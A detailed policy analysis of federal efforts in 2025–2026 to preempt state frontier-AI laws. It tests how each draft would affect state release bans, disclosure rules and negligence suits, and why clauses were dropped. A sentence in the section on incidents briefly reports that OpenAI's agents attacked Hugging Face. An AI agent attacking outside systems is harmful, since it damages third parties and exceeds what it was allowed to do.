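The House passed the first attempt at preemption in May 2025 as part of a large budget bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulated AI models or systems, apart from laws of general application. Bullock writes that the moratorium would have replaced those state laws with "essentially nothing". States could not have enforced a ban on release or even a disclosure law. Negligence suits would probably have survived, because negligence law applies to everyone.

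New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, including its ban on release, while the moratorium was before the Senate. Senators had rewritten the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money, because a budget bill that needs only a simple majority can't include provisions unrelated to the budget. On 1 July they voted 99–1 for an amendment by Republican Marsha Blackburn that removed the moratorium.

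In November, President Trump said that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). By then, Republican lawmakers were again circulating preemption language (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes, but the final bill left it out.

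### The executive order of December 2025

On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and deny some broadband funds to the states that had them. It also asked for a proposed federal law that would preempt state laws that conflict with the administration's AI policy, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*.

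Trump's order did not invalidate any state law. Federal statutes and treaties override state law, but a president's instructions do so only when they rest on a power granted by the Constitution or Congress. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a memorandum from President George W. Bush could not make Texas courts set aside their own procedural rules, even to carry out an international court's judgment. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order, and Illinois enacted SB 315 the following July.

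The funding threat is also limited. Congress sets the conditions on federal grants, and an agency can't add new ones unless Congress has authorized it to. Even if a condition is valid, a state can turn down the money and keep its law.

The task force could argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce too heavily, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in small pens, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states. California could similarly argue that it may set conditions on AI models sold to Californians, wherever the developer trains them.

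The federal government does not appear to have sued over any of the three state frontier laws. It intervened in a suit that xAI brought in April 2026 against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Colorado has since replaced that law with what Bullock calls less onerous requirements. xAI had also sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argued that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets. A developer could try the same arguments against the disclosure duties in SB 53, but they fit poorly against a ban on release, which does not require the developer to publish anything.

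### The White House framework of March 2026

In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress bar states from regulating AI development and from penalizing developers when someone else uses a model unlawfully. The second restriction would have removed much of the purpose of a state release ban, which is meant partly to prevent misuse. It might also have limited negligence suits over misuse, depending on whether "penalize" included damages.

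Blackburn, whose amendment had removed the moratorium, published a draft that month to create "one federal rulebook for AI". According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the draft would also have imposed a duty of care on developers and required safeguards for children. It seems Blackburn could accept preemption if federal rules replaced the state ones.

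Jung argues that preemption will need a bipartisan compromise even with all three federal branches involved. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, which neither party has alone.

### The June draft: "specifically regulating the development"

Section 121 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) was the first bipartisan attempt at preemption. It would have barred states from keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The word "targeting", which some summaries use, appears only in the draft's findings, so a court would start with the phrase "specifically regulating".

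The clause would have lasted three years and covered every AI model, including those far below the frontier. It made exceptions for:

- laws of general applicability
- remedies under a state's common law, such as damages for negligence
- laws that apply to "activities occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model
- powers that the act itself gives to state officials.

Negligence suits were therefore safe from preemption. Even without the second exception, the words "law or regulation" would have helped plaintiffs, because the Supreme Court in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002) read similar words in a boat safety statute as covering legislation and rules but not common-law claims.

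The effect on disclosure laws was less clear. Trahan's office said the draft would preempt AB 2013 and part of a California law on watermarking. It said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but Roll Call noted that the bill did not distinguish between federalizing and preempting a law. In practice, states would have lost their own rules on safety frameworks but could have enforced the federal ones. A state attorney general who opted in could have sued over the audit duties for fines of up to $1 million a day, but a federal suit over the same violations would have paused the state's case. States would have had no ban on release to enforce, because the federal rules did not include one.

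It was also unclear how much else the clause would have voided. Some commentators thought it covered only the three frontier laws and later ones like them. Bullock disagrees, and compares the wording with that of other federal statutes. "Specifically regulating" is narrower than "relating to", which can void a law that merely refers to the subject. But it is broader than "expressly regulates", which covers only laws that regulate the subject on their face. Bullock expects courts to look at a law's practical effect, and so to void Colorado's new statute and a Texas law against developing AI systems for certain abusive purposes. Some state laws on children's chatbots might be voided too, if companies could comply only by retraining their models.

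### Testing the June clause on New York's ban

If New York had kept its original ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk, and its attorney general had sued to stop the launch of the hypothetical $300 million model, the developer would have asked the court to dismiss the suit under section 121.

The exception for general laws would not have covered New York's ban, which applied only to AI developers. The state would have relied on the exception for deployment, because its ban restricted deploying a model and left developers free to train any model they did not release. The draft expressly protects laws "governing the implementation, deployment, distribution, offering, or use" of AI products.

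The developer would have replied by citing the definition of "development", which includes deciding before deployment whether a model "satisfies applicable safety or capability thresholds". An unreasonable-risk standard is a safety threshold, and a developer complies with the ban by deciding before deployment whether its model meets that standard.

It would also have cited *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), which Bullock discusses. California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk, and a federal statute barred states from adding to the federal rules on slaughterhouse operations. The Supreme Court struck down the sales ban as applied to slaughterhouses because it "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". If the ban were allowed, the Court reasoned, a state could regulate anything inside a slaughterhouse by banning the sale of the product. California's sales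 ban survived in *Ross*, where no one claimed that a federal statute preempted it. A release ban that is lawful today could therefore fail once Congress passes a preemption clause.

New York has the better textual argument, because the meat statute had no exception protecting laws on sales. But Bullock expects courts to void a law if companies can realistically comply only by changing how they develop models, even if the law is framed as regulating deployment. The outcome might then have depended on how the developer could reduce the risk. If a filter around the finished model would have been enough, the state could have argued that its ban did not regulate development. The developer would have had a stronger case if only retraining would have worked.

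Even if New York had won, the ban would have been harder to enforce. Section 121 would probably have voided the act's duties to write a safety protocol and test for unreasonable risk, because they apply before deployment. Without those duties, the attorney general would have lacked the state-law records needed to prove a breach of the ban.

American Action Forum also questions where the draft draws the line between development and deployment. Congress could settle that question for release bans by adding another exception, such as this invented one: "Nothing in this section preempts a state law that prohibits making a model available in the state because of the risk it poses." Without such an exception, a state that wants its ban to survive should put it in a separate section from any testing duties and include a severability clause, so that a court can strike down the duties and leave the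 ban in force.

### The July bill: "new substantive obligations"

The FRONTIER Act replaced that wording with a list of subjects. Section 9 of the U.S. House text bars states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and verification, and incident reporting. Unlike the June clause, section 9 has no expiry date.

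For release conditions, the effect depends on the form.

| State condition | Effect of section 9 |
|---|---|
| Risk condition, like New York's original ban | Probably survives, since it is not on the list |
| Testing condition met by the developer's own tests | The duty to test probably survives, but a new duty to report the results does not |
| Testing condition that requires outside evaluators | Barred if new |
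| Approval condition | Barred if new |

The bill's auditing category expressly includes any requirement that a developer obtain certification, registration "or other approval" as a condition of release.

A developer would still have two arguments against a risk condition. Section 9 protects state laws on the use of AI only if they impose no obligations on developers over "model development, training, evaluation, or release", which suggests that Congress meant to keep states out of release decisions. But those words limit an exception and do not add release to the list of barred subjects. The developer could also argue that a state ban obstructs the emergency-order system in section 8, but that section limits only other *federal* action and does not mention states.

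The word "new" causes more trouble. If it means obligations that a state creates after Congress acts, SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and SB 315 all remain in force. If it means obligations beyond those in federal law, parts of all three could be preempted. The ban on "enforcing" as well as "adopting" state rules gives the second reading some support. The first reading could be awkward to apply in Illinois, which enacted its audit requirement in 2026 but does not require the first audits until 2028. A drafter should replace "new" with a date and say whether that date refers to when the state passed the law or when the duty starts.

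AB 2013 is probably safer from preemption than under the June draft, because section 9 of the bill covers training disclosures only if they relate to catastrophic risk. The bill also protects state laws on harm to children, which removes one source of opposition.

Most negligence suits should survive too, because section 9 protects generally applicable laws and requirements that do not target AI developers. But the bill drops the June draft's express protection for common-law remedies and bars any "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" in the listed areas. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the word "requirements" in a medical device statute included common-law duties. A developer could cite that case against a claim that it should have warned the public about a dangerous capability, because a duty to warn resembles disclosure. It could also argue that a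 court order requiring outside audits, after a suit like Bonta's, is a barred "order". Restoring the June draft's sentence on common-law remedies would answer the first argument and weaken the second.

### The Senate draft and Anthropic's bill

The September draft by Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan. The text was not published, so outsiders could not tell whether the override covered every AI law, only those on catastrophic risk, or only those weaker than the federal rule. Its scope would have decided whether a state's release ban survived. The draft's power to block models might have partly replaced such a ban, but federal officials would have decided when to use it.

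Anthropic's confidential bill, leaked in October, would also have overridden some state laws. The Next Web reported that the company called the wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. If the rewritten clause still displaced state release bans, a state that bars the release of models posing an unreasonable risk would have to leave those releases to federal officials, who could act only against an imminent catastrophic risk.

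### One national rule or many

The case for a single rule is stronger for release than for most subjects. A developer usually launches a model everywhere at once, so a ban in one large state can delay the launch nationwide. A developer could block users in New York, but it can't keep published weights out of the state. If several states banned the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk, their courts could also disagree about the same model. The June draft's findings call AI development a matter of "national economic significance" that requires uniform federal oversight. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan also cited the need for uniformity in a joint op-ed.

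Bullock also argues that federal agencies are more competent to regulate because they have far more staff and technical expertise than any state, and some of the best evidence about weapons is classified. Illinois requires audits but gives no agency express power to write rules for them, so auditors paid by developers may compete to be the least demanding. California can't do much about a company that publishes a thin safety framework, and Bullock cites xAI's as an example. A federal agency with power to set minimum standards could require more.

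The complaint about a patchwork is weaker for frontier laws than for AI laws in general. The California, New York and Illinois laws share most of their text, and a developer can meet the stricter reporting deadline everywhere. OpenAI cites the three laws as evidence of a consensus. Its June blueprint proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt the states' common rules and then preempt the states.

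Supporters of state action point out that states have passed laws while Congress has not. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling, and called preemption a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The June draft did not do this for release bans, since it would have put all of them at risk without creating any.

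Bullock worries most about laws that states have not yet written. Models will probably become more dangerous between 2027 and 2029, and states might then pass rules that were politically impossible in 2026. A three-year bar would cover much of that period, and Congress might not update its own law in time. On this view, New York's experience supports leaving states free to try again, because its legislature has already passed a release ban.

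Both sides could accept a narrower trade, in which Congress preempts state rules on a subject only where it sets a working federal rule on that subject. Bullock calls this "one-to-one preemption" and thinks most of the AI safety community would support it or stay neutral. Congress could then void a state ban on release only by enacting its own release condition.

### The gap before federal testing works

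Replacing state laws with federal testing can fail, even on fair terms, if the state laws end before the testing is ready. Preemption can take effect in a day, but a testing office needs time to acquire staff, methods and equipment. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examines OpenAI's blueprint and warns of a gap in which "operative state law is gone" and the federal system cannot yet function. The blueprint would set a deadline for the federal pre-release evaluation, after which a developer could launch even if CAISI had not finished.

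The House texts have the same problem. Section 121 of the June draft had no delayed start, so it would have preempted state laws on the day of enactment. The Commerce Department would then have had 60 days to establish CAISI under the new statute and three more months to appoint its director. For about five months, states could have been unable to enforce their rules while CAISI had no permanent director.

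The July bill could leave a longer gap. Section 9 would also apply at once, but large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors to check compliance. If "new" obligations include those in existing state laws, a developer could stop following the framework it published under SB 53 up to a year before federal law required it to publish one.

One supporter's statement, collected by Capitol Releases, asked Congress to make sure "state laws are not preempted until their federal replacements are ready". A drafter could do that by delaying each part of the preemption clause until a specified event occurs. For example, a clause could read, "A state requirement for independent assessment remains enforceable until a licensed organization has completed its first assessment under this Act." An event that outsiders can check is a safer trigger than a certificate from the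 Secretary of Commerce, who could sign it too early or never.

The end of a preemption period also needs careful drafting. The June draft's audit section would have expired after three years, on the same day as its preemption clause. State laws could then have revived just as the federal audits stopped, but section 121 also barred states from "establishing" new laws during the three years, so a state might have been unable to prepare a replacement in advance. The draft should have let states pass laws during that period as long as they took effect only after it ended.

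### November: keeping stronger state rules

By late November, the leading House proposals had moved away from broad preemption. Hashim and colleagues found that Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act would all leave stronger state laws in force. The table compares them with the earlier attempts.

| Proposal | State ban on release | State disclosure laws | Negligence suits |
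|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May 2025 | Unenforceable for ten years | Unenforceable for ten years | Probably survive |
| Executive order, December 2025 | No direct effect | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Probably barred | Probably barred | Uncertain when others misuse a model |
| June draft | Disputed | Mostly barred for three years | Survive |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Probably survives | New ones barred; existing ones disputed | Mostly survive |
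| Senate draft, September | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Unclear until rewritten | Unclear until rewritten | Unclear until rewritten |
| Revised FRONTIER, SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts | Survives if stronger | Survive if stronger | Probably survive |

Whether a state rule is "stronger" than a federal one is easy to judge when the two differ only in degree. For example, a state deadline of 24 hours for reporting incidents is stricter than a federal deadline of 72. The comparison is harder when the rules differ in kind. Suppose the MONITOR Act's reviewers test and approve the $300 million model, and New York's attorney general then sues under a revived ban. New York would argue that its rule is stronger because it stops a release that federal law permits. The developer would answer that federal experts had already judged the risk and that a state court should not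 overrule them.

A clause that protects state law in general terms may not settle that dispute. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a federal safety standard let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint, and the statute expressly preserved common-law liability. The Supreme Court still rejected a suit claiming that Honda should have installed an airbag, because the suit would have removed a choice that federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers. A developer with federal approval could make the same argument against a state ban that removed its freedom to launch.

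Congress can prevent that argument by stating whether federal approval overrides a state ban. In a bill that sets a federal minimum, an invented clause might read: "A state may prohibit the deployment of a frontier model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, whether or not a federal official has approved the model." A sponsor who wants federal approval to be final should say so just as plainly, so that state legislators know their own bans could stop only models that federal officials had not approved.

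## Judging why a clause was dropped or kept

Comparing two versions of a bill shows what changed and between which dates, but not why. For most of the clauses below, the only evidence about motive comes from people who took part and had an interest in how others saw the result.

| Clause | Form | Who would decide | When it changed | Outcome | Public evidence of the reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
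| Blumenthal–Hawley licence | Approval condition | Federal oversight body | Between the 2023 framework and the 2025 bill | Testing condition in its place; in committee | None |
| Romney group's licence | Approval condition | Federal oversight body | Between the April 2024 framework and the December bill | Test and blocking power in its place; lapsed | A sponsor's remark about consultation |
| SB 1047 auditor's certificate | Approval condition | Private auditor | Assembly amendments, summer 2024 | Annual audit in its place | None |
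| SB 1047 release ban | Risk condition | Developer, then a court | Governor's desk, September 2024 | Vetoed with the bill | Veto message, which does not mention the ban |
| RAISE Act release ban | Risk condition | Developer, then a court | Governor's desk, December 2025 | Removed by chapter amendment | Approval message and participants' accounts |
| FRONTIER Act orders | Blocking power | Commerce Secretary | Between the June, July and November 2026 versions | Added, then extended; not enacted | Sponsors' and commentators' accounts |
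| Senate negotiators' draft | Blocking power | Federal government, subject to a court | Talks of September 2026 | No agreement | Press reports, partly from aides |
| SAFE AI Act | Risk condition | Developer, under federal standards and tests | No known change | Discussion draft | Not applicable |
| MONITOR Act | Approval condition | Federal government | No change since 3 December 2026 | Introduced | Not applicable |

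The three approval conditions from 2023 and 2024 all disappeared before a full chamber voted on them. Both state risk conditions survived every vote and were lost only when the bills reached the governor. No single explanation covers both patterns. The governors' veto power best explains when the two bans were lost, and the incidents of 2026 best explain why stricter clauses came back. Lobbying probably shaped what replaced the ban in New York, but there is less public evidence for that.

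The state cases also overlap. Hochul copied SB 53, and Illinois followed it. CSIS found that largely the same companies gave input on all the frameworks it compared, and that key state lawmakers coordinated their bills. The three enacted laws without a release ban are therefore closer to one decision that two other states copied than to three separate judgments against a ban.

### Industry lobbying

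Lobbying explains the outcome in New York fairly well. Hochul's draft left out provisions the industry had opposed, and CSIS reports that the bill's outside audits had met "fierce opposition" before they were dropped. But both legislatures passed release bans over the industry's objections, and Illinois enacted an audit requirement in July 2026.

In its July 2024 letter, Anthropic blamed most of the opposition to SB 1047 on provisions that had little to do with safety. Wiener's August amendments removed several of those provisions, yet many opponents did not change their position.

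Lobbying disclosures are of limited help in judging why a clause was dropped or kept. A company's quarterly federal report lists the bills its lobbyists worked on and its total lobbying spending, but not how much it spent on each bill or what wording it wanted. Two companies could list the same bill while asking for opposite changes.

#### The campaign against Alex Bores

Campaign spending is easier to trace. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, the super PAC that advertised against the RAISE Act, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with a candidate. The group started too late to have caused the SB 1047 veto or the cuts that New York legislators made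 in June 2025.

Leading the Future's largest fight came after the New York ban was dropped. It spent about $8 million against Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor, when he ran for Congress in Manhattan. Super PACs that favor AI regulation, including one backed by Anthropic, spent $19 million to support him. Micah Lasher beat Bores 39% to 35% in the Democratic primary of 23 June 2026, according to City & State (2026).

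The result is weak evidence that the industry's money worked. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports that a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent another $10 million for Lasher. With that included, outside spending on the two sides was almost equal. Lasher was also the expected winner, and after the vote he pledged to pursue the same AI regulation agenda as Bores. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) warns against taking the result as a sign that future candidates will avoid the subject.

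The spending may have been aimed more at other politicians than at Manhattan's voters. Bores complained during the campaign that the spending would deter other lawmakers, according to Newsday (2026). Adam Kovacevich, head of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such campaigns are "partly about sending a signal to other politicians". Both men have an interest in promoting this explanation.

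Since the primary, House members of both parties have proposed stronger release conditions than anything in New York's final act, so any deterrent effect has been far from universal. Its full extent can't be measured, though, because nobody can count the bills that members decided not to write.

Industry money does not all go to one side, either. AI-related super PACs had spent more than $50 million on the 2026 elections by late June, and nearly $28 million of that came from groups favoring safety rules, Rogelberg reports.

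#### What the companies now say

Some developers' public positions have also moved.

| Company | Earlier position | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047, August 2024 | California's rules should go beyond reporting, August |
| Anthropic | Enforcement before harm only in narrow cases, July 2024 | Government should be able to block unsafe deployments, June |

OpenAI's change is partly a return to an earlier position. CSIS notes that the company openly advocated licensing powerful models in 2023, but a year later it opposed a bill that required no licence. A company's support for regulation in principle is thus a poor guide to what it will do when a specific clause is close to becoming law.

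*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that by October 2026, leaders of frontier companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. President Trump resisted, citing competition with China. If lobbying by developers was the main obstacle, Congress should now find it easier to pass a release condition, which the votes of the next Congress will test.

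### Immature tests and vague standards

If immature science were the main reason for weakening these bills, legislators would have cut the parts that depend on good tests and kept the rest. Comparing versions of each bill can show whether they did. SB 1047's August amendments fit this pattern, since they removed the requirement that developers specify every test before training.

Gaps in testing science do not explain why New York legislators removed the RAISE Act's whistleblower protections, along with its audits, in June 2025. Protecting an employee who reports a danger requires no such science, and CSIS describes these protections as highly effective and cheap. The release ban, which prescribed no particular test, remained in the bill after those cuts.

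In 2026 members of Congress proposed the kind of pre-harm enforcement that Anthropic had called premature in 2024, although the Institute for Security and Technology thought the necessary methods were still missing. The sponsors may have reasoned that the evidence of danger had improved faster than the means of measuring it, but that is a guess.

Concern about vague wording explains some of the edits but none of the removals. It fits California's change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". It fits Hochul's rewrite less well, since she could have defined the standard. She and Newsom also signed laws with loose wording. Officials seem to object to vagueness mainly when a breach could stop a release.

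### Governors and the threat of preemption

California's legislature can override a governor's veto only with the votes of two thirds of the members of each house. In the final votes on SB 1047, the 29 in favor in the Senate would have been enough, but the 49 in the Assembly were five short.

Veto power gives a governor leverage but doesn't explain what the governor wants. The outcomes in New York and California may have differed because Hochul could substitute a milder frontier law, SB 53, for the bill before her. Newsom had no such law to copy when he considered SB 1047, and he had no power to rewrite the bill.

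The explanation has limits. Illinois's governor signed an audit requirement that New York's legislators had already given up. A veto also doesn't explain why the senators' groups dropped their licences before introducing a bill, unless they expected resistance later. Sponsors often soften a bill because they expect resistance, but comparing texts can't detect this.

The threat of federal preemption fits fewer cases. New York's legislature passed its ban while the Senate was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and Illinois enacted its law a month after the release of a House draft that could have displaced it. No comparable federal attempt was under way when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Hochul's rewrite fits best, as it came in the same week as Trump's order against state AI laws.

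### More capable models and real incidents

The federal bills became stricter during 2026, most likely in response to events. CSIS reports that after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos in April, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order that would allow models to be released only "after they've been proven safe". The idea was surprising because the administration had opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

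A capable model had prompted consideration of mandatory review, but the order Trump signed in June provided only for voluntary review. Warnings about biological threats had likewise failed to save New York's ban.

Incidents may persuade officials more than forecasts do. Proposals for stronger federal powers multiplied after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. But the companies' positions changed over the same months and a midterm election was approaching, so the increase can't be attributed to the incidents alone.

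A sponsor also risks little by writing a strict clause into a bill that is far from a vote. New York's ban passed both houses, but none of the 2026 federal clauses has got that far. The incidents explain why members proposed those clauses, but it is too early to say whether members will keep them.

### What the polls can explain

Public support for AI oversight was high before either governor acted. A memo from the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) cites a YouGov poll from September 2024, the month of Newsom's veto, in which 72% of Americans wanted more regulation of the AI industry. It also cites a Gallup survey from September 2025, three months before Hochul's rewrite, in which 72% said independent experts should test AI products. Because public opinion was favorable both times, it can't explain why some clauses survived and others did not.

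Four polls from 2026 dealt more directly with safety rules or the pace of AI development: AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the AP-NORC survey described in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
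|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, 10–11 June | A bill requiring companies "to conduct safety tests before releasing these systems to the public" | 71% support, 13% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute | Same | Required or voluntary government review before release | 65% required, 22% voluntary |
| Verasight | 1,690 adults, 18–19 June | Independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment | 89% support, 11% oppose |
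| Verasight | Same | Federal authority to block a system found to pose a risk | 80% support |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, published 30 September | Independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | 2,140 adults, 24–28 September | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |

Differences in method explain part of the gap between 71% and 89%. The AI Policy Institute gave respondents arguments for and against the bill, including that it would "slow innovation", and 16% were not sure. Verasight's answers add up to 100% without an unsure group. The institute also recruited from opt-in web panels, so its stated margin of 4.2 points probably understates the uncertainty. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight framings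 in its survey.

Democrats and Republicans backed the testing bill equally, at 72%. Support for required review varied more by age, with only 50% of voters under 35 preferring it.

The polls' main weakness for a drafter is that they barely distinguish between forms of the clause. The testing question omitted what should happen to a model that fails. Verasight's blocking question covered only models already found to pose a risk, so it left out the hardest dispute, which is over who makes that finding and how much risk is too much. Verasight also found 89% support both for requiring companies to disclose test results and for review before deployment, so a governor who replaced a ban with disclosure could cite the poll as easily as the ban's supporters could.

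Many people also lack firm opinions on the details. In a Verasight poll taken while the Commerce Department was restricting Anthropic's models, 56% of respondents said they did not know enough to answer when asked whether they trusted the government or the company more to judge a model's safety.

AI also ranked low in importance to voters, 29th of 39 issues, in a Blue Rose Research survey cited by Rogelberg, though it was rising faster than any other issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. An official who drops a release condition therefore upsets a majority that is unlikely to vote on the issue and pleases a few companies that follow every draft.

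Preemption is the one proposal that clearly lacks public support in the polls. Only 16% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents wanted to bar states from regulating AI, while 50% would let states regulate it until Congress acts.

### Signs that a clause is about to be weakened

These signs come from a handful of cases and can mislead. Wiener's August 2024 amendments, for example, narrowed SB 1047's ban in some ways and widened it in others.

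- **The definitions change and the ban does not.** This happened to New York's ban days before the vote, so compare the definitions first.
- **The provisions that produce evidence go first.** The RAISE Act lost its audits before its ban. Once a breach is hard to prove, the ban is worth less to its supporters and easier to trade away.
- **A deadline slips past the launch.** Watch for "concurrently with" or "within 30 days after" where an earlier text said "before".
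- **The clause depends on an institution that does not exist.** SB 1047's auditor's certificate went this way.
- **Supporters stop mentioning it.** Some advocates of the RAISE Act left its ban out of their descriptions. A clause that nobody defends in public is cheap to give up.
- **A milder law passes elsewhere while the bill waits.** California's SB 53 overtook the RAISE Act in this way. Talk of "alignment" or a "patchwork" usually follows.
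- **The executive sends back a whole new text.** The ban is then already gone, as in New York, and its sponsors have to bargain to get it back.
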